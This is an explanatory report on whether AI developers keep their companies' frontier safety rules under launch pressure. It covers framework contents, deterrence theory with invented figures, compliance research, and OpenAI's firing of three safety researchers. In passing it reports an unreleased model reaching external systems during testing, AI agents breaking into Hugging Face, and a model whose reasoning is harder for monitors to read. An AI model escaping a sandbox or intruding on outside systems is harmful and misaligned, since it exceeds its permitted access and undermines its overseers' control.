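# Whether AI developers follow internal safety rules under commercial deadlines

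## What internal AI safety rules ask of developers, and what counts as breaking them

Companies that build the most capable AI models have internal safety policies, which are rules for how their staff test, secure, monitor and release those models. The published part is usually called a frontier safety framework, after the "frontier" models it covers, and it bases the safeguards a model needs on how dangerous the model's abilities are. The developers who have to follow the rules are the researchers, engineers and security staff who do the work, and their managers. They also have launch dates to meet, and a required test can take longer than the time left before launch. Few outsiders have been able to measure what developers do then, so much of the evidence comes from other workplaces, where researchers have studied rule-following for longer.

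METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the duties in these frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 has since turned them partly into law by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

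### What the rules contain

A framework starts by setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Developers run capability evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the framework calls for safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run it. Others, such as filters on dangerous requests, limit what users can do with the released product. The framework also sets rules on who decides about release and when work has to stop.

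METR found that all twelve frameworks include safeguards on deployment and eleven cover the security of model weights, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a less thorough test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. METR's count is generous because it records only whether a halting condition exists. Stelling and colleagues scored how clear and binding the halting commitments were, and no company got more than 50%.

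Developers also have working rules beneath the framework that outsiders seldom see. Some cover test environments. For example, a model being tested for hacking should run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system. OpenAI tightened its sandboxing, network access and permissions in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Other rules cover monitoring and access. In a company survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, at least two companies reported that they give only staff with a research need access to "helpful-only" models, and only for a limited time. One reported keeping logs of all internal use for at least 30 days.

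Developers' rules on confidential information are visible to outsiders mainly where a company limits them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) commits the company to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would keep staff from raising safety concerns in public.

### One model from training to release

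Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, approves these threat models. Evaluators then test the model while it is still in development. One such model was Astra, which OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that after evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" ability in cyberattacks.

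That label determines when safeguards must be in place. A model at the High level needs them before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

Before OpenAI releases a model, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then makes the final decision. Leadership can accept the remaining risk, and it can also decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. For major launches, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its testing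 and its reasons for deploying, usually in a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests.

Executives and directors therefore hold the formal power to stop a model like Astra, while the advisory group can object. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's ability to override the group. The index also notes that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, learn of it afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rival models pose anyway.

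Companies use new models internally before releasing them to the public, and the safety checks at that stage vary widely. In its Future of Life Institute survey response, given before the Astra finding, OpenAI reported that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. A second company reported no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, and a third reported making the same effort as for a public launch.

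### Five ways to depart from a rule

Adherence means doing what a rule requires, when the rule requires it. Suppose a rule requires developers to finish testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before they release it. A developer that finishes the test a week after launch has broken the rule, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The statement "the company didn't do the test" can describe quite different events.

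| Departure | In the example | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An individual skips a step | An engineer marks the test as complete without running it | Yes |
| A team does the step late or thinly | The team runs a fraction of the questions, or finishes after launch | Yes, although the file may show a completed test |
| A manager orders the step skipped | A product head tells the team to ship without the test | Yes, and the manager answers for it |
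| An authorised person grants a waiver | The officer whom the policy empowers to make exceptions approves release without the test | No |
| The company rewrites the rule | The company removes the test from its policy before launch | No, once the new version is in force |

In all of these cases, the model launches without full test results. Counting only breaches would miss waivers and rewritten rules, which let a company follow its rules perfectly and still release an untested model. The remedies also differ. The threat of dismissal may deter an engineer from falsifying a file, but it won't prevent a waiver that an executive is entitled to grant.

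A manager's order to set aside a safety rule is a waiver only if the manager has the authority to grant one. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, but a manager without that power breaches the framework by telling a team to release a model before the group has reviewed its safeguards.

Some cases are harder to judge. Suppose a team runs every evaluation in full, but on a version of the model from three weeks before launch, and training continues after that. If the rule requires testing the released model, the team's work was thin, even if its records look thorough. If the rule requires a fresh analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, as Anthropic's does for public launches between its periodic Risk Reports, the team may have complied. Whether it did depends on somebody's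 judgement of how much more capable the later version was. Most frameworks give little guidance on this. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at 10% or less on how they account for improvements made after a model's main training, and seven at 10% or less on how often they promise to evaluate.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered cases where a model crosses a threshold before the required safeguards are ready. The company committed to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until those safeguards were in place. The policy therefore allowed a launch with interim measures, without a waiver. The launch would break the policy only if those measures were too slow or too weak, and both "promptly" and "acceptable" are open to interpretation.

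Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, or else to track and report noteworthy deviations. If a team switches off a monitoring tool for a week to meet a deadline, it may well have broken a working rule, but the company has still kept its published promise as long as it tracks and reports the lapse.

Some rules are impossible to break because they only permit an action. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", so leaving the system on would not violate that rule. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves releases, and can receive staff reports of noncompliance, though staff may instead take them to an executive who does not report to that officer. In March 2026 Anthropic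 published an expanded reporting policy that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, which is sensible because so many cases are unclear.

### Risk culture and speaking up in twelve frameworks

People often find out about a skipped test only because a colleague mentions it, so it matters what companies promise to those who speak up. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined these promises in their December 2025 assessment of the twelve published frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, 25% that it addresses it partially, and 75% that it addresses it in substantial detail. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed every score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere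 to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Three of the criteria deal with culture: the tone that leadership sets, risk culture (such as training and safety drills), and whether the framework has clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture of speaking up.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
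| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Companies score either high or low on protections for employees who speak up, with few in between. Anthropic earned 90% for anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, a route to the board when the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, and limits on non-disparagement terms. Seven companies score 10% or less. OpenAI's framework refers to a whistleblower policy but contains no commitment against retaliation. The culture criteria together make up only 2.5% of the overall score, so a company's total shows almost nothing about how it did on them.

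These scores cover only the text of the frameworks, not other documents or internal practice. Some of the higher marks are based on little evidence. For example, xAI's 50% for risk culture came from a statement that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The *AI Safety Index*, which used evidence up to June 2026 and looked beyond the frameworks, gave xAI an F for governance and accountability and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Meta's framework scores 0% on speaking up, yet the index rates the quality of Meta's separate whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but adds that Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The assessors disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced.

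### How adherence is measured

The easiest measure to collect is stated intention. A researcher asks a developer whether she would run the full test if launch were two days away. She answers with no deadline and nothing to lose, knowing which answer her employer would like. Even if she says yes and means it, she may not run the test, because the computing time runs out or her manager decides otherwise. Her answer is some evidence of what she would do if the choice were hers, but we can't use it to predict an order from above or a rewritten policy.

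A company's promises, like an employee's intentions, may not predict behavior. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, with the best record on measures such as watermarking and the worst on the security of model weights. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The *AI Safety Index* calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but that verdict is based partly on the companies' lobbying and sales practices, not only on whether they follow their internal rules.

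Self-reports are people's or companies' accounts of what they did. They are better evidence than stated intentions because they concern real events, but respondents still choose how to answer. When the Future of Life Institute asked about internal safeguards, one company replied that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product. Admissions deserve more trust than claims of compliance. OpenAI, for example, had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that outside tests came after internal deployment.

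An auditor produces an audit record by checking files against the rule. The audit can catch the engineer's false entry and the late test if the auditor sees the raw logs. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only procedure, not whether the safeguards worked, so a superficial test filed on time could pass. Seven of the twelve frameworks score 0% on internal audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep access to non-public information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework".

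Incident reports record conduct under real conditions, which makes them hard to fake, but they are a skewed sample. A skipped test that does no visible harm produces no incident, and an incident can happen even when everyone followed the rules, if a rule was too weak. Outsiders also may not see a company's records, even when it keeps good ones. Anthropic, for example, documents each report of noncompliance and updates its board every quarter, but it doesn't have to notify the public, even when an investigation confirms a breach with a material safety risk.

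## How the severity, certainty and speed of punishment affect rule-following

Companies can threaten to punish staff who break a safety rule, for example with a reprimand, a lost bonus or dismissal. Deterrence theory explains when such threats work. It grew out of the eighteenth-century writings of Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who held that people weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against what they may lose. On this view, a punishment deters better if it is more severe, more certain and quicker to follow the breach. Criminologists have tested the theory on offenders, and other researchers have tested it on office workers' compliance with their employers' computer-security rules. There is much less research on AI developers, and none of the studies below took place inside a frontier laboratory.

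### The expected-cost model

The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its modern form. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the offender as an ordinary decision-maker who picks the option with the best expected result. In the simplest version, a person breaks a rule when

B > p × C

where B is the benefit of breaking it, p is the probability of punishment and C is what the punishment would cost that person.

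Suppose an engineer can meet a launch date only by skipping a required safety test. (The figures here are invented.) Meeting the date would earn her a $30,000 bonus. She thinks skipping the test carries a 5% chance of dismissal, which would cost her $400,000 in lost pay and shares. The expected cost is $20,000, which is less than the bonus, so she skips the test.

| Situation | Probability of punishment | Cost of punishment | Expected cost | Does she skip the test for $30,000? |
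|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Certainty doubles | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Severity doubles | 5% | $800,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Severity doubles and certainty halves | 2.5% | $800,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

The case in the last row could easily happen. If a company doubles the severity of its penalty, colleagues may become reluctant to report each other and managers may become reluctant to impose it. In that case, the harsher penalty deters no more people than the old one did.

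An employer also reaches the limit of how severely it can punish fairly soon, because it can do little worse to most employees than dismiss them. With the cost fixed at $400,000, the engineer will run the test only if she thinks the chance of punishment for skipping it is above 7.5%. If the bonus doubles to $60,000, she has to think it is above 15%.

An engineer who skips a test is punished only if somebody notices that the test is missing, traces the gap to her and decides to punish her. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 50% and 20%, the overall chance of punishment is 5%. Better record-keeping raises the first two figures, but it doesn't make punishment more likely if managers never punish people who launch on time, because the third figure is then zero.

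When a product head orders the engineer to skip the test, refusing has a cost too. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing would lose her the same job, its expected cost is $40,000, while the expected cost of obeying is still $20,000. She therefore skips the test even without a bonus. A sanction aimed at engineers can't do much in this case, and it may never reach the product head, who made the decision.

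The basic formula can be extended to include speed. In the case where certainty has doubled, the expected cost of skipping the test is $40,000. Suppose the engineer, like many people, cares less about later losses and divides them by 1.2 for each year of delay. A punishment one year away then counts as a cost of about $33,300, and she still runs the test. At two years it counts as about $27,800, which is less than the bonus, so she skips the test. A slow investigation can therefore cancel the effect of better detection.

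So far, certainty and severity have been interchangeable. Becker's fuller version measures satisfaction, or utility, instead of money:

EU = p × U(Y − C) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the person's income if she breaks the rule and escapes punishment, and U is the utility she gets from a given income. A 1% rise in p lowers her expected utility by 1% of p × [U(Y) − U(Y − C)]. A 1% rise in C lowers it by roughly 1% of p × C × U′(Y − C), where U′ is the utility of one more dollar. For a cautious person, each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. This makes the second reduction larger than the first, so she responds more to severity, while a person who likes risk responds more to certainty. Becker concluded that if offenders respond more to certainty than to severity, as many people believed, then in this model they must like risk.

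Becker was mainly interested in public policy. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that he reasoned that crime and the effort to fight it both cause losses, so some amount of crime keeps society's total loss to a minimum. The authorities can reach that amount by setting the punishment and the probability of catching and convicting offenders. An AI company faces a similar choice. Checking every test takes skilled staff away from other work, whereas writing a harsher penalty into the staff handbook takes almost no staff time. If the simple formula were complete, the company would do better to choose the harsher penalty.

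### Why getting caught matters more than the sentence

Durlauf and Nagin reviewed the evidence for crime policy and found very substantial evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime, but little evidence that harsher punishment adds a strong effect. They therefore regard the police as the most important part of the criminal justice system. *Deterrence* (2013), a review of the field for economists, reports that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, whether the authorities hired more officers or deployed existing ones differently. Studies of longer prison terms found a modest effect at most.

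Those studies looked at increases to prison terms that were already long, whereas many breaches of workplace rules carry light penalties or none. Adding five years to a twenty-year sentence may deter hardly anyone, but a company that replaces dismissal with a reprimand could still weaken deterrence.

The US National Institute of Justice's guide for policymakers, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), draws on a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. The guide describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Being caught and being punished are separate events, and Nagin distinguishes them in *Deterrence*, a chapter on criminal justice reform. He concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than the severity of any punishment that follows. Criminologists had previously credited the certainty of punishment.

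The same probably holds at work, because if a reviewer finds the missing test before launch, the engineer has to run it after all and loses the benefit of skipping it. If a check before launch catches half of all skipped tests, her expected benefit falls from $30,000 to $15,000. That is below the original expected cost of $20,000, so she runs the test even though the threat of punishment hasn't changed. A check after launch can't reduce her benefit in this way, because she already has the bonus.

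People can respond only to the risks they perceive. An engineer guesses her chance of being punished from what has happened to colleagues. If a company punishes offenders secretly, its staff may think punishment is unlikely even when it is very likely. Tyler (2024), who reviewed research on perceived risk, found that people's estimates of the risk often affect how frequently they break rules, though not always. He ranks likelihood first among the three features of punishment, speed second and severity last.

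Developers differ from the people in most of this research. They usually have well-paid jobs to lose, which should make them easier to deter. But a skipped test has no immediate victim who might complain, and the person who skips it may believe she is helping her employer. Employees who break computer-security rules are a closer comparison.

### Employees and computer-security rules

Most large organisations have information-security rules for staff, such as locking their computers and keeping confidential files off private devices. Like safety tests, these rules take time away from the work that managers reward, and neglecting them usually does no visible harm. Researchers ask employees how likely, severe and quick they think punishment would be, and whether they follow the rules or intend to.

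*A meta-analysis of deterrence theory in information security policy compliance research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies covering 10,547 observations. It calculated average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and corrected them for measurement error. Formal sanctions come from the employer, while informal ones include losing colleagues' respect.

| Perceived feature of the sanction | Studies | Observations | Average correlation with compliance | 95% confidence interval |
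|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal severity | 28 | 8,406 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Formal certainty | 33 | 10,286 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Informal severity | 4 | 976 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Informal certainty | 4 | 976 | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Speed | 4 | 1,838 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |

These are small to medium effects. Squaring the correlations shows that formal certainty accounts for about 11% of the differences in compliance between employees and formal severity for about 8%, so most of the differences are due to other factors.

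Certainty ranks above severity, as it does in criminology, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Speed ranks last here, while Tyler ranked it second. With only four studies of speed, neither ranking is secure, and Trang and Brendel urge particular caution about this result. Some theorists think delay weakens a threat, as in the example of the two-year investigation, while others reply that waiting for a punishment can be as unpleasant as the punishment itself.

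Workplaces also differ widely around these averages. Trang and Brendel estimate that the true correlation between the severity of formal punishment and compliance mostly lies between 0.04 and 0.54. This range runs from practically no connection to one strong enough to make severity among the more useful predictors of compliance.

Some of the spread depends on why people break the rule. Severity had a correlation of 0.40 in studies of malicious or partly malicious acts, such as unauthorised access, and 0.24 in studies of breaches without malice. Certainty showed no reliable difference between the two groups, at 0.30 and 0.36. A developer who cuts a test short to meet a deadline belongs in the non-malicious group, where certainty has a clearer lead over severity. Trang and Brendel didn't test that gap directly, but the two confidence intervals barely overlap.

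Certainty was also more strongly linked to doing what a policy requires (0.41) than to avoiding what it forbids (0.27). Trang and Brendel had expected the reverse. If the result holds, it is encouraging for AI safety rules, because many of them require staff to do something, such as run an evaluation or write a report.

The correlation between certainty of punishment and rule-following also varied with national culture. It was 0.56 in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, such as China and South Korea, and 0.29 in countries such as the United States and Germany. The higher figure comes from eight studies. For an American laboratory, 0.29 is the better guide.

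These correlations don't prove that the threat of punishment caused anyone to comply. Conscientious employees may assume that their employer catches offenders. A well-run company may also have both good monitoring and staff who would follow the rules without it. An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing only the threat, but Trang and Brendel excluded effects from such experiments.

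The outcome measures are weak as well. Studies that used imaginary scenarios gave about the same results as studies that asked people about their own workplaces, and Trang and Brendel conclude that both methods are adequate. But the workplace studies included questions about what respondents intended to do, so the agreement doesn't show that either method measures what people actually do.

Individual studies contradict each other more than the averages suggest. *Exploring the Drivers of Content Entrepreneurs’ Compliance with Generative AI Policies* (2025) includes an overview of this earlier research on employees:

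- Straub found that both certain and severe sanctions reduced computer abuse.
- Li, Zhang and Sarathy found that a higher chance of detection made people more willing to follow rules on internet use, but that severity had no effect.
- Herath and Rao found that certain detection strengthened the intention to comply and that severe penalties weakened it.
- Johnston, Warkentin and Siponen found that informal sanctions worked, while formal sanctions and speed did not.

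Trang and Brendel's data include two papers by Herath and Rao, based on a single sample of 312 people, in which severity correlated positively with compliance (about 0.24). Yet severity had a negative effect in Herath and Rao's own analysis, which also took account of what respondents' colleagues did and expected. This difference helps to explain the confusion about severity, because a simple correlation can make severe penalties look effective when the effect really comes from working among people who follow the rules. Sanctions also tend to lose their effect in studies that measure the excuses people make for breaking a rule.

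A broader meta-analysis of 95 papers sorted 401 possible influences on security compliance into 17 categories, and the researchers judged that much of the field had framed its theories poorly. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers should examine deterrence theory's basic assumptions directly before applying it to workplace security. One such assumption is that people weigh the consequences before they act. The engineer with the $30,000 bonus does this, but a team doesn't if it tests an outdated version of a model because nobody noticed the update. A heavier penalty couldn't have influenced that choice, because the team didn't know it was making one, though it might make the team check more carefully next time.

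### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a case in which adding a sanction apparently made a breach more attractive, which the expected-cost model rules out. The paper reports a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children and a teacher had to stay behind.

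The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the following weeks, late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but late arrivals stayed at the higher rate until the study ended three weeks later.

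Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Before the fine, parents may have felt that they were imposing on the teacher's kindness, and afterwards they could see themselves as customers paying for extra childcare. Alternatively, parents may not have known how the centre would respond to lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the centre dropped the fine. Parents who had come to see extra childcare as a service they could buy would find it harder to feel apologetic again, and parents who had learned that the centre was lenient would not forget it.

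Adding a term to the model shows how the first explanation works. Let g stand for the discomfort of doing something wrong, expressed in dollars. A person now breaks a rule when

B > p × C + g

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has no penalty for late safety tests, but an engineer would feel so bad about delivering one late that she would need more than $35,000 to do it. A $30,000 bonus isn't enough, so she finishes on time. The company then announces that it will deduct $5,000 from her pay for every late test. If her discomfort stays the same, she would now need more than $40,000. But if she starts to see the deduction as a fee for an extension, and her discomfort falls to the equivalent of $10,000, she would need only a little over $15,000, so she takes the bonus and delivers late. The deduction is certain and fast in both cases.

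People are most likely to treat a small sanction as a price when they know the amount in advance, gain more than they pay, and can pay again without further trouble. Size is therefore only one factor. A reprimand may cost an engineer no money, but it doesn't work as a fee for breaking the rule, because it shows her that the company disapproves and a second one may put her job at risk. The Haifa experiment tested only a small fine, so a large one might still have deterred the parents.

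Companies can treat penalties as prices too. If a company expected to earn an extra $10 million by launching on time, it could pay California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation of its framework and still be $9 million ahead. Executives might still be deterred if they also expected an investigation or the loss of customers, which may hurt the company more than the fine.

### Rewards, sanctions and AI developers

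*Investigating the Impact of Rewards and Sanctions on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability*, a 2026 paper by German researchers for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, examines what makes AI developers take responsibility without being told to. Most research on security compliance is about what stops people from breaking rules. The paper reports an online experiment with 264 participants that compared rewards with sanctions as ways of governing developers, and tested how these and the participants' own motivation affected "proactive AI accountability behavior".

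The term covers actions that developers take on their own initiative, beyond their formal job, that help explain their decisions or clarify who is responsible for what. Writing down the reasons for a design choice before anybody asks would be an example. The strongest influence on such behaviour was flexible role orientation, psychologists' term for seeing wider problems as part of one's own job even when the job description leaves them out. Rewards and sanctions affected that outlook. The researchers recommend rewards to encourage it and sanctions to guard against initiatives that could do harm.

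This is the most direct experimental evidence on AI developers and sanctions, but it measures initiative, not adherence to rules. A developer who runs every required test and does nothing more would score low on initiative despite following the rules perfectly, while one who voluntarily documents her work might still skip a test the day before launch. The experiment therefore can't show whether sanctions make developers follow rules. Its findings are more relevant where a rule leaves room for judgement, such as whether a slightly improved model needs new tests, because a developer with a broad view of her job is more likely to raise the question.

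The group had earlier been more pessimistic about sanctions. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, set out five propositions before collecting data. They drew on self-determination theory, which holds that people do a task for its own sake when they feel competent at it and free to choose it. They proposed that rewards would increase developers' sense of competence and autonomy, and that sanctions would reduce both. They also proposed that developers who were more motivated to do a task for its own sake would take more initiative.

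On this account, praise for careful documentation shows a developer that she is good at the work. Criticism after a mistake may convince her that she isn't, and a threat makes the task feel like somebody else's demand. Nguyen and colleagues expect rewards to support autonomy only when they leave people a choice, and autonomy to suffer when managers leave developers no choice. A compulsory safety test leaves no choice by design, but a company might accept some loss of enthusiasm in return for knowing that the test will take place.

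The 2026 experiment was based on a different theory, proactive motivation, and identified role orientation as the main driver, so it isn't a straightforward test of the five propositions. Still, the group had expected in 2024 to show the drawbacks of sanctions, and by 2026 it recommended keeping them alongside rewards.

Nguyen and colleagues also reviewed 24 studies on sanctions for AI accountability and found no agreement on what the punishments should be. Suggestions included public criticism and fines, as well as apologies and compensation for people a system had harmed. For rewards, the group favoured bug bounties, payments to people who find and report faults. The social network X has run one for bias in its algorithms. Because bounties reward people for finding others' mistakes, they could also make detection more certain.

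Adam and Benlian, in *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability in Open Source*, note that open-source projects such as TensorFlow, a widely used set of tools for building AI systems, depend on voluntary contributions and often have neither rewards nor sanctions. Because security incidents have made it important that contributors write reliable code, Adam and Benlian ask whether developers can feel accountable for their code without outside enforcement. Volunteers can leave a project, so they are a poor guide to how salaried employees behave under a launch deadline, but their example suggests that people may take care for reasons that deterrence theory leaves out.

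Research on people who use AI tools fits the classic theory more closely. *Exploring the Drivers of Content Entrepreneurs’ Compliance with Generative AI Policies* used interviews and a survey to study people in China who earn money from online content. Creators who thought punishment for misusing AI was more certain, more severe or faster expressed a stronger intention to follow the rules. Talking with other creators made punishment seem more certain and faster, but not more severe. The certainty of punishment mattered less to creators who felt strong social pressure to comply.

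These creators use finished AI products and answer to the platforms that publish their work. No manager can order them to break a rule, and they don't decide whether a model is safe to release. Their answers therefore show how users respond to the threat of punishment, and shouldn't count as evidence about the developers who build the models.

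## What AI companies have punished, and what they have not

AI companies sometimes dismiss developers for breaking internal rules, and a few cases have become public. Almost all the evidence comes from press reports, company statements and posts by the people dismissed. The best-documented case, at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, involved confidential information, not a safety test.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

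Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked at OpenAI on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated after a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Many models write out their intermediate steps, and safety staff read these to find out why a model misbehaved. Wang had signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

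On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that security staff called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Some of the researchers had set their messages to him on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

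OpenAI's research leaders explained the firings in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They denied that the researchers' safety concerns played any part. They wrote that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They added that the company generally keeps employment matters private. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details.

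All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Each describes a different conversation, in interviews with the Journal and in posts that The Indian Express and Financial Express quoted.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
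|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The same comment on Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and left it in place after she asked to lose it; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The company had no problem with the access itself |

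OpenAI's comment on Wang makes her case the hardest to follow, because it sets aside the only reason she says she received.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its recent promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside colleagues. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on the blog thezvi). OpenAI stood by the dismissals but said it agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

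### Where the two accounts conflict

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that the company was developing its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Both could be right, because a general ban on sharing secrets can be clear and still leave an employee unsure what he may tell an outside investigator who needs to see internal records. Greenblatt's position made this harder, since he worked for Redwood, had a METR contract to help read the records of the attack, and was campaigning against less readable models. Permission to discuss the attack with him wouldn't have covered the design of Astra.

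They also disagree about motive. Balesni calls the firings pretextual, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". A real breach wouldn't disprove this, because an employer can punish a breach it would have forgiven in a less troublesome employee. Testing his claim would require comparing how OpenAI treats staff who used Signal the same way but hadn't criticised the company. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If he is right, many of his former colleagues may have used them too, but OpenAI has published nothing that would allow the comparison.

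By the end of October, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three researchers allegedly mishandled or who received it, so the central claims remain unverified. It may have ordinary reasons for saying so little, since naming the information could reveal it and employers often avoid discussing former staff in public. Neither side can use any messages that disappeared as evidence. The source of the story about Astra is also unknown, as the three researchers and Greenblatt all deny being behind it.

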